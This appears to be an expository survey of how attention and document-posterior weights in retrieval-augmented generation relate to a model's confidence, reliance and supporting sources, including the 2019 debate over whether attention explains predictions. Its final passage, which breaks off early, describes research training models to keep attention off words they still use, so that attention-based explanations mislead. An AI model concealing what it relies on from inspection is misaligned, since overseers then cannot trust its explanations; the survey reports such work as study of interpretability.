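# Attention over retrieved documents: what it shows about a language model's certainty and its sources

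## What the weights over retrieved documents are, and three things they might show

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model then writes its answer with those documents as part of its input. The search can supply material missing from the model's parametric memory, which is the information stored in its parameters during training. Such material might include a company's files or yesterday's news. As the model writes, it or the surrounding system assigns numerical weights to the documents, and most designs recompute them for each word. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read these weights, which might indicate where the answer came from or how certain the model was.

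Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system has the basic parts in simple form. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, computed one vector per passage, and these vectors formed the index. For each question, a second encoder produced another vector, and the retriever picked the few passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with it. The generator, a language model, then wrote the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a process called decoding.

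Newer systems add more steps around this core. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lays out a sequence in which a system may rewrite the question before searching, search by exact words as well as by vectors, rerank the candidates with a second model, and trim what remains before the generator receives it. In "agentic" RAG, the model also decides as it works whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. The weights discussed here arise after these steps, once K documents have reached the generator.

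### Two ways for weight to fall on a document

Most systems put the question and all K documents into a single prompt, which the generator processes as one string. The weight on each document comes from attention, a mechanism inside the network.

The other arrangement runs the generator K times, each time with the question and one document, and mixes the K predictions for the next token. Lewis and colleagues built their system this way. *CONCORD* (2026), a design for documents that must stay on separate devices, writes the mixture as

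p(next token) = Σ ω(d) · p(next token | document d, text so far)

where the sum runs over the documents and ω(d) is the weight of document d at that step. Suppose two documents have weights 0.7 and 0.3, and the token "Berlin" has probability 0.9 given one and 0.1 given the other. The mixture gives it 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The weights may stay at the document prior, a probability for each document before any output exists, or they may shift with every token towards the documents that predicted the text well, which makes them a document posterior.

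*BERAG* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for preferring separate runs: a long list of documents can overflow a single prompt, models tend to make too little use of material in the middle of a long input, and a shared prompt leaves each document's contribution unclear. The drawback is that no run contains two documents, so an answer that needs a name from one and a date from another can only be put together by mixing the runs' outputs.

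A mixing weight also acts much closer to the output than an attention weight does. It multiplies a probability in the final prediction, while an attention weight multiplies a vector in the middle of the network, with much computation still to follow. But even a mixing weight can mislead. If the model's parameters already hold the answer, all K runs may predict the same token, and the mixture will then predict that token whatever the weights are.

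### Attention inside one prompt

Language models of the kind discussed here are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. (This "query" is a vector and has nothing to do with the user's question.) At the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j so far, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension n, and passes the scores through a softmax:

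αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √n) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √n)

output of the head = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The softmax turns the scores into nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector vⱼ by its weight and adds up the results. Without the division by √n, dot products of long vectors would grow large and push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which would slow training. A mask gives every later token a score of minus infinity, and therefore a weight of zero, so each prediction depends only on the text so far.

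Because the weights must sum to 1, the model has to assign them somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant, and many models put a good part of the weight on the first token, whatever that token is. A weight also doesn't determine how much a token contributes, since a large weight on a short value vector adds little. Above the first layer, the vector at a position in document 3 has already absorbed material from documents 1 and 2, which precede it in the prompt, so weight on document 3 can carry the content of document 1.

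### A document's share, and the entropy of the shares

For one head and one output token, the document attention share is the sum of the weights αⱼ over a document's tokens, divided by the sum of the weights over the tokens of all K documents.

Suppose there are five documents, and a head places 0.30 of its weight on the first token of the prompt and 0.20 on the question and the answer so far. The remaining 0.50 goes to the documents, with 0.40 on document 1 and 0.025 on each of the other four. Dividing by 0.50 gives document 1 a share of 0.80 and each of the others a share of 0.05. These shares don't show how much weight the documents received in total. A head with only 0.01 of its weight on the documents, split in the same proportions, would have the same shares.

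Entropy condenses the five shares into one number for how spread out they are:

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The share of 0.80 contributes 0.179 and each of the four shares of 0.05 contributes 0.150, for a total of 0.78 nats. The maximum for five documents is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, reached when all shares are equal. Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, which is 0.48 here. It is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one document has all the weight. Normalising lets us compare a prompt of five documents with a prompt of twenty. One document holds four fifths of the weight in this example, even though 0.48 may sound like a moderate spread. An even split over about 2.2 documents would also have an entropy of 0.78 nats.

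The weights described so far are for one head and one output token. Llama-2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 sets of weights at every position. Summarizing them requires a rule, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same answer.

One way to combine the weights is to average them across all heads and layers, as Wang, He and Xiong (2024) do in *RAGViz*, a tool that displays attention over retrieved documents. But different heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a football report and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head of the model Phi-3.5-mini puts high weight on the three field-goal distances in the report, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated words. In a layer that *Can Language Models Actually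 Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines, six heads carry the signal about which document is right, and six others give that document a weight of 1/N among N documents, however large N is. Averaging all twelve dilutes the signal. Other methods therefore use only selected heads. *AttnComp* (2025), a method for discarding irrelevant documents, builds on heads in the middle layers.

The result also depends on whether entropy is computed before or after averaging across heads. Suppose one head puts all its document weight on document 1 and another puts all of it on document 2. Each has an entropy of zero, so the average of their entropies is zero. But averaging their shares first gives an even split between the two documents, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A report of "high attention entropy" may therefore describe heads that each spread their weight across documents, or heads that each focus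 on a different document.

Researchers must also choose which tokens' weights to use. In the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", only the last word answers the question, and the weights used to predict "is" may give no information about the source of "Berlin". Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry average over all the tokens of the passage whose sources they want to find. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead averages over the tokens of the question, which gives a score before there is an answer. To get the weights for a single word, one has to look one position earlier, because the weights that help predict "Berlin" belong to the position of the token before it.

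How to handle document length is perhaps the choice most likely to mislead. Summing over a document's tokens favours long documents, because they have more tokens to receive weight. Suppose that in the example document 1 has 400 tokens and the other four have 25 each. The mean weight per token is then 0.40/400 = 0.001 in document 1 and 0.025/25 = 0.001 in each of the others. Shares computed from means are all 0.20, and the normalised entropy rises from 0.48 to 1. But the mean is biased against a long document that holds the answer in a single sentence. *Attention Weights as an Indicator* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the aggregation method as a factor to investigate alongside the quality and position of documents. A figure for attention entropy means little unless the aggregation method is given with it.

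### Confidence, reliance and support

Mathematically, low entropy over documents means only that the attention is concentrated. People would like to infer three kinds of things from it.

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Confidence is calibrated if, among answers given probability p, a fraction p are right. Confidence is computed from the distribution over possible words, which is separate from the one over documents and has its own entropy.

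Reliance is how much the output would change if someone removed or altered a document. The usual way to measure it is ablation, which means removing part of the input, or switching off part of the model, and measuring the effect. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete chosen sources from the prompt and record the drop in the log-probability of the original response. They count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by a factor of two or more.

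A document supports a statement if its content backs the statement. A reader can judge this from the two texts alone, without considering the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if another model wrote the same sentence, the same documents would support it. The paper calls such a source corroborative. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues use "contributive" for sources that cause the model to generate a statement.

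Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to pull these apart, and it stretches easily to five documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 2 praises Berlin's night-life, document 3 notes that Bonn was the capital of West Germany, and documents 4 and 5 are about Munich and the Rhine. Three imaginary models answer, with invented probabilities:

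| Answer | Probability with all five documents | Document removed | Probability without it | Does that document support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Berlin | 0.60 | 1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Bonn | 0.90 | 3 | 0.02 | No |

The model that answers "Bonn" is confident and depends heavily on document 3, which it has misread. Removing that document lowers the log-probability of the answer by ln 45, about 3.8 nats. The model at 0.60 is unsure, yet it depends on document 1, which supports its answer. In the top row, the model is sure and the answer is right. Document 1 states that answer, but removing it changes nothing. If the probability also stays at 0.99 with no documents, parametric memory was enough. A citation of document 1 would pass any check that the document supports the answer and still misstate where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call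 such a citation post-rationalised, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) takes its title from this case.

If removing a document changes nothing, the model didn't need that document, but it may still have used it. If documents 1 and 2 had both named the capital, the model could have answered from either one, and removing them one at a time would have made both look unused. The model's memory can also supply the answer when a document is removed. Altering the text is a better test. Replacing "Berlin" with "Hamburg" throughout the documents should make a model that was copying switch to Hamburg. If the model in the top row still gives Berlin 0.99, that is about as strong as evidence from input tests can be that it didn't use the documents.

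A map of attention weights can be judged by two standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and a plausible one convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the type of highlight tells them whether the answer is correct, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. For the same reason, they hold that human judges cannot certify faithfulness. An attention map that highlights the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" looks convincing to a reader, even in the top row of the table, where it may be wrong about the source.

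RAGViz suggests that when a model produces a false statement with attention concentrated on particular documents, the error probably lies in the retrieved text, and that diffuse attention points to parametric memory. This infers how much the model relied on the documents from how concentrated its attention was. The tool also lets the user remove a document and generate the answer again, and this ablation can contradict the attention map. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly describe heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested by erasing those parts. They doubt that any method will pass every such test, and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. The tests are themselves proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and their results can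 vary from one model or task to another.

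## The document posterior in the original RAG model

In Lewis and colleagues' system, the weight on a document is a probability, and simple arithmetic connects it to the probability of each word. Their generator was BART, a transformer with about 400 million parameters. Their training data paired inputs with outputs but did not label which document supported each output, so they treated the document as a hidden variable and summed over the candidates. They compared two ways of computing this sum.

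### Two ways to sum over documents

Write x for the question, z for one of the K retrieved documents, and yᵢ for the i-th token of the answer. The retriever supplies the document prior p(z | x), which is proportional to the exponential of the inner product between the document's vector and the question's vector. The first model, RAG-Token, mixes the documents afresh at every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

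RAG-Sequence follows each document through the whole answer and mixes only at the end:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Both are approximations because they sum over K documents and ignore the rest of the 21 million passages.

The order of the sum and the product affects the probability of an answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens, a name and then a date, and two documents each have a prior of 0.5. Document A gives the name a probability of 0.9 and the date 0.1, while document B does the reverse. RAG-Token gives each token 0.5, so the answer gets 0.25. RAG-Sequence gives the answer only 0.09, because neither document gives both tokens a high probability. If document A instead gives both tokens 0.9 and document B gives both 0.1, RAG-Token still gives the answer 0.25, but RAG-Sequence gives it 0.41.

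On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers, RAG-Token got 44.1% of answers exactly right and RAG-Sequence got 44.5%. But RAG-Token did better at writing clues in the style of the quiz show Jeopardy, which give a fact about a person or thing that the player has to guess. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because such clues often contain two separate pieces of information, which may come from different documents.

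### The posterior for one token

For RAG-Token, the joint probability of drawing document z and then producing the token yᵢ is the document's prior times the token's likelihood given that document. Adding these products over all K documents gives the token's total probability. Bayes' rule divides one by the other:

p(z | x, y₁…yᵢ) = p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / Σ_z′ p(z′ | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

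The document posterior is the fraction of the token's probability that came from the run with document z. If that run contributed 0.3 of a total probability of 0.4, the posterior is 0.75.

RAG-Token does not use the document posterior to generate text. It starts every token from the same prior over documents. The posterior can be computed only once the token is known, so it describes a token the model has already generated.

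### The Hemingway example

Lewis and colleagues plotted the posterior for one Jeopardy clue. Given the input "Hemingway" and five retrieved documents, RAG-Token wrote a clue naming two novels, "The Sun Also Rises" and "A Farewell to Arms". Document 1 mentions "A Farewell to Arms" and document 2 mentions "The Sun Also Rises". The posterior was high for document 2 at the word "Sun", and document 1 dominated at the start of the second title. But after the first token of each title, the posterior flattened across the five documents.

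Their explanation is that the model needed a document to start a title but could finish it from parametric memory. To check this, they gave the opening words to a BART model trained on the same task without retrieval. Given "The Sun", it completed the title and went on to write a clue. Given a longer prompt that stopped at the "A" of the second title, it wrote "A Farewell to Arms", although "A Moveable Feast" would also have fitted.

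A less expected result of the check was that BART, given only "The Sun", named "The Sun Also Rises" twice. It could finish the title "A Farewell to Arms" but did not start it. RAG-Token's posterior peaked on document 1 where that second title begins, so in this example the peak marks a place where a document seems to have made a difference.

The flat stretches are harder to interpret without the BART test. When the priors are equal, a flat posterior means that all five runs gave the token the same probability. The prediction did not depend on any particular document, but it might still have depended on having one of them, since all five could have contained the title. The BART test makes that unlikely here, but it used a separately trained copy of the generator and covers only one clue, which the paper chose as an illustration.

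*CONCORD* provides a count from a larger sample. It ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on two machines with two documents each. Across 500 Natural Questions items, the second machine's documents changed the chosen token in about 22% of the steps that used them. In the rest, the first machine would have written the same token by itself. This suggests that a particular document decides only a minority of tokens. It doesn't show that the posterior was flat in the other steps, because two runs can agree on the most likely token and still give it different probabilities.

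The model can also produce a whole answer from memory. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer to a Natural Questions question, RAG still got 11.8% right, where a system that can only copy from the documents would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may have relied on clues in documents that didn't state the answer. Later methods try to separate the contributions of memory and documents directly.

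Another experiment suggests the opposite. The same team listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 copy it named 70% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2018 copy 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The model's parameters were the same in every case, so the documents must have determined most of these answers. The posterior alone can't show this, because it would be flat if all the retrieved passages named the same president.

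### A peak is not confidence

A posterior can be peaked even when the model is unsure. The table gives four invented cases, each with five documents whose priors are all 0.2. The last column gives the token's probability after removing the document with the highest posterior, or any one of the tied documents if there is a tie, and rescaling the remaining priors to sum to 1.

| Likelihood of the token given each document | Token probability | Highest posterior | Token probability after removal |
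|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all five | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 for all five | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 for one, 0.1 for four | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 for one, 0.001 for four | 0.0048 | 0.83 | 0.001 |

The posterior peaks most sharply for a token that the model would almost never write. One document makes that token twenty times as likely as the others do, and the posterior depends only on such ratios. In the first two rows the posterior is flat, even though one token is nearly certain and the other has a probability of one in a thousand. When the priors are equal, a peak shows that the documents lead to different predictions for the token.

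In RAG-Token the relation between peaks and confidence even runs backwards to some extent. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so a document's posterior can't exceed its prior divided by the token's probability. Turned around, this gives a ceiling:

token probability ≤ prior / posterior

If a document's weight rises from a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 0.8, the token's probability was at most 0.25. If the token's probability is 0.9, a document with the same prior cannot rise above about 0.22. The posterior would have flattened after "Sun" for any continuation that the model was nearly certain of, regardless of the source of that certainty.

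A peak in the posterior can also come from the retriever. If one of five documents has a prior of 0.8 and the generator gives the token a probability of 0.9 with each document, the posterior on that document is still 0.8 and the token's overall probability is 0.9. The generator contributed nothing to this peak, so judging what it did with the documents requires comparing the posterior with the prior.

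That comparison does measure reliance, at least in the narrow sense of what happens when a document goes missing. With the text so far held fixed, removing document z multiplies the token's probability by

(1 − posterior) / (1 − prior)

In the last row of the table this is 0.167 / 0.8, or 0.21, which reduces 0.0048 to 0.001. A mixture is unusual in that we can calculate the effect of an ablation from a formula, without running it, which we can't do for attention inside a single prompt.

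Even here, the posterior doesn't show whether a passage supports the answer. In the earlier example, a model misreads a passage about West Germany and answers "Bonn". The run with that passage would give "Bonn" a high probability, and the other runs would give it a low one. The posterior would then peak on the passage and correctly identify it as the source of the answer, even though the passage doesn't support "Bonn".

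### How the weight builds up in RAG-Sequence

RAG-Sequence also computes a posterior, but it multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of all the tokens so far. Suppose two documents have equal priors and the first makes every token twice as likely as the second does. In RAG-Token, the first document's posterior is 2/3 at every token. In RAG-Sequence, it rises from 2/3 after one token to 32/33, or about 0.97, after five.

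Small preferences therefore add up. If one document makes each token 10% more likely than the other does, it holds 0.99 of the posterior after fifty tokens. A long answer can produce a sharp peak even though neither document mattered much for any single word, so comparing the posterior's entropy between short and long answers would be misleading.

In RAG-Sequence, the posterior after each token is also the mixing weight for the next one. If a sixth token has a likelihood of 0.9 under both documents, the posterior stays at 0.97, while the per-token posterior in RAG-Token returns to 0.5. The ceiling on the token's probability uses the weight carried over from the previous token instead of the original prior, so the posterior can be sharply peaked on one document while the next token has a high probability. The flattening in the Hemingway plot depends on RAG-Token starting again from the prior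 at each token. In a RAG-Sequence plot, the weight on document 2 would have carried forward from "Sun" until the second title shifted it.

The decoding method can sharpen the weights further. Choosing each word from a single mixture over the documents is harder with RAG-Sequence than with RAG-Token, so Lewis and colleagues ran a separate search for good answers with each document. Their thorough version then scored every candidate answer under every document. For longer outputs they used a faster version, which gives a candidate zero probability under any document whose own search didn't produce it. If only one document's search produces an answer, the posterior for that answer is 1 on that document, even if other documents would have made the answer fairly likely.

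### Retrieval collapse

The posterior also explains how the retriever learns. Training raises the probability of the correct output, and the slope of its logarithm with respect to a document's retrieval score is, for RAG-Sequence,

posterior − prior

For RAG-Token the slope is the sum of these differences over the tokens. Documents that predicted the output better than average gain score, and the others lose it. On the Natural Questions development set, training the retriever in this way raised RAG-Sequence's accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%. (Other systems take the training signal from the generator's attention.)

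The signal disappears if the generator ignores the documents, because every document then gives the output the same likelihood. The posterior equals the prior, and the slope is zero. In an appendix, Lewis and colleagues report this kind of failure in early experiments on tasks such as story generation. The retriever "collapsed" and returned the same documents regardless of the input. The generator learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. The two faults would tend to preserve each other, since the generator gains little from documents unrelated to the input, and the retriever gets no correction when the generator ignores what it returns.

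They suggest that retrieval may have collapsed because stories need facts less than questions do, or because longer outputs give the retriever less informative gradients. In either case, a collapsed system can still have a strongly peaked posterior, because the posterior matches the prior and nothing forces the prior to be flat.

A milder version appeared in a question-answering task where many items couldn't be answered from Wikipedia. The team tried adding an empty "null document" to take the weight when retrieval found nothing useful, but it didn't improve results. The model had already learned to retrieve one particular set of documents for questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval. Weight on those documents indicated that retrieval was not much use, rather like the attention that many models place on the first token of a prompt.

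Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, trace a related weakness to the training objective. In an open-ended conversation, several passages may suit the last remark, but the training data contain only one reply, based on one passage. The likelihood of that reply is used both to identify the passage behind it and to train the generator to use whatever suitable passage it receives, and improving one of these makes the other worse.

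One remedy was a second retriever that sees the correct reply during training and learns to model the posterior. It can search the whole collection, whereas Bayes' rule can only reweight the K documents already found. On conversations about Wikipedia topics, it placed the right passage among its top ten 88% of the time. When the ordinary retriever, which doesn't see the reply, was trained with the second as a guide, its score on the same measure rose from 53% to 64%. The overlap in distinctive words between the generator's replies and the top passage also rose, by 19% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the generator had underused its documents when trained with the original objective.

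### Per-document weighting since 2020

Several recent methods have gone back to separate runs, with weights that they calculate in other ways.

Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, define each document's weight by the model's confidence. They run the model separately with each document, compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each token, and set the weight proportional to exp(−entropy / τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favor low entropy. They tested this on prompts in which one document held the answer and the rest were distractors, similar passages without the answer. A standard retriever scored the right document above a distractor only about 57% of the time, and weights based on retrieval scores did no better than equal weights. Entropy was usually lower with the right document. Compared with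 putting all the documents in a single prompt, weighting by entropy improved accuracy for most positions of the right document.

*Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) keeps the retrieval score but drops the mixture. The method runs the model separately with each document, adjusts each run's token scores by contrasting them with a run that has no documents, and adds a bonus for the document's retrieval score. It then outputs the token with the highest score in any run. In a trace of a question that needed two documents, the model moved from one document to another partway through the answer, much as in the Hemingway plot. Taking the highest score gave 64% on HotpotQA, a benchmark of such questions, against 56% for a mixture. On Natural Questions, where one document is usually enough, the mixture did slightly better, with 87% against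 85%.

However, their trace must credit each token to a single document, even when all the runs predict that token equally well. The retrieval score then breaks the tie, so consecutive tokens credited to one document may show only that the retriever ranked it first.

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding*, a method from Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, addresses retrieved documents that contradict each other. It gives each document two scores. For the first, q, the model reads the document and the question and answers yes or no to whether the document contains enough information; q is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. The second, c, is 1 minus a measure of entropy over the ten likeliest next tokens in that document's run, and the system recomputes it at every step. The sum s = q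 + c picks out a best and a worst document, and the next token comes from

logits = logits(all documents) + ε · [logits(best) − logits(worst)]

ε = min(1, s(best) − s(worst))

Logits are the model's raw scores for tokens before the softmax. The first term uses the ordinary single prompt, so every document stays available. The second term shifts the choice of token towards the best document and away from the worst.

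The test used 568 questions about invented companies, which no model could answer from memory. Each set of five documents had one with the correct answer, one with a wrong answer, one with an outdated answer and two irrelevant ones. The sets of ten also had only one correct document. A language model judged the answers.

| Model | Five documents: single prompt | Five documents: dual confidence | Ten documents: single prompt | Ten documents: dual confidence |
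|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.44% | 16.73% | 7.39% | 12.15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.78% | 21.48% | 10.56% | 13.03% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14.96% | 20.25% | 10.92% | 12.32% |

The method had the best result in 28 of 30 settings across this test and four standard benchmarks, though its gain on the standard benchmarks was often less than one point. With five documents, it took about 1.2 to 1.7 times as long as a single prompt, and with ten, up to 2.5 times as long.

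Accuracy remained low, and part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the judge saw only the first sentence of each answer. In one example, the single-prompt model began by correctly noting a discrepancy between the documents and was marked wrong, while the new method committed to an answer and was marked right. A system that reports a conflict before resolving it would do badly on this test.

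The ablations give more direct evidence of what the weights mean. With Qwen3.5-2B and five documents, choosing documents by q alone worked as well as using both scores. Choosing by c alone cut accuracy by 6.34 points, to 10.39%, the worst of all the variants and slightly below the ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that a misleading document can still produce a confident prediction. This is consistent with the results of Qiu and colleagues, because their distractors contained no answer. Low entropy can help separate a document that has an answer from one that doesn't, but a model can copy an outdated sales figure as easily as a current one.

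The formula for c may be part of the reason it performed poorly, though. It turns logits into evidence almost linearly, whereas a softmax exponentiates them. If one of ten candidate tokens has a logit of 25 and the other nine have 15, a softmax gives the first more than 0.999 of the probability. The formula's entropy is still 2.26 nats, compared with 2.27 if all ten logits were 15. With logits of that size, c is almost the same for a nearly certain run as for an undecided one. If ε is then computed from c alone, it stays close to zero and the method reduces to the ordinary prompt, which would explain scores as close as 10.39% and 11.44%.

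None of these methods gives a posterior for documents that share a single prompt. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a prompt as a mixture, but over abstract concepts, with one term for the concept that the retrieved passages share and another for everything else. Individual documents have no terms in this mixture, so Bayes' rule can't give each one a posterior probability.

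## The dispute over attention as explanation

When all the documents share one prompt, attention weights are the closest thing to a posterior. In 2019, before Lewis and colleagues published their system, researchers were already arguing about whether such weights explain a model's output. The models in that dispute were mostly small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and pass a running summary from each word to the next. They sorted texts into a few classes, and most had a single attention layer on top, which produced only one set of weights per text.

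### Do the weights match other measures of importance?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, so each word's vector could hold information from the whole text. The attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. For comparison, they also built a version without recurrence, in which each word's vector depended on that word alone. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about news stories, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

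They compared the attention weights with two other measures. The first was the gradient, which is how sharply the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

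| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (hockey) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Discharge summaries (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across all tasks, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in the BiLSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 in the models without recurrence. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed more closely with each other than with attention.

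Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is a ground truth, and that a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. But the same noise should have lowered the correlations in the models without recurrence, and those stayed high. They suspect the cause is the BiLSTM's vectors, because the vector at each word may contain information from any other word. The attention weight applies to that vector, but a heat-map displays it on the word itself.

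### Do different weights give different predictions?

For the second test, they changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight.

Jain and Wallace then searched, for each text, for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was". The model's output was 0.01 with either set, meaning it was almost certain the review was negative. Shuffling the weights in that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and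 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

The main exception was discharge summaries of patients with diabetes. A few words are usually enough to identify this diagnosis, and moving attention weight off them changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace also found that peaked (low-entropy) weights were only slightly harder to replace without changing the output. Every dataset had many texts in which one word had a high weight, yet a very different set of weights gave the same output. For those texts, low entropy did not show that the prediction depended on the highly weighted word.

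In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their models classified reviews and Yahoo questions into five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

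Zeroing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one. But in models that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test cases. This is probably partly because texts repeat information, so a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith also zeroed attention weights from largest to smallest until the predicted class changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. If attention ranked the vectors well, no other order should have needed fewer removals. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder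 verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the adversarial search. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters, so no actual model had produced the adversarial weights. A film review has around 180 words and the output is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same output.

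Their second objection was that an alternative explanation doesn't make the first one false. They say attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The two documents that name Berlin as the capital are a similar case, since pointing to either would be reasonable. But the argument is weaker for "waste" and "was", because few people would accept "was" as a reason to call a review negative.

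They then ran their own tests on BiLSTMs, first training versions whose attention weights were all equal. The F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at best 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. They dropped the two news datasets because a task that a model can do without attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

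Next, they trained adversarial models that had to match the original model's outputs on every text while producing different attention weights. This is harder than searching one text at a time, but on all four remaining datasets they found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and F1 scores about equal to the original's.

Finally, they froze the weights from each model into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, trained it on the same task, and recorded its F1 score.

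| Source of the frozen weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, although the adversaries themselves classified those reviews about as well as the original models did. (On diabetes the comparison is less fair, because the adversary in this test had itself dropped to 0.690.)

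This is good evidence that ordinary training puts weight on words that are useful for the task in general. But a word can be a good clue to the label and still have played no part in one model's decision about one review. The frozen weights are therefore little evidence of what a model relied on, and the trained adversaries show that a model can reach the same decisions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that their adversaries should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention, but they defend using attention for plausible explanations.

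### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention off particular words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective,

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

which grows as the forbidden words gain weight. In each task, the forbidden words were ones that the model needed for its best accuracy.

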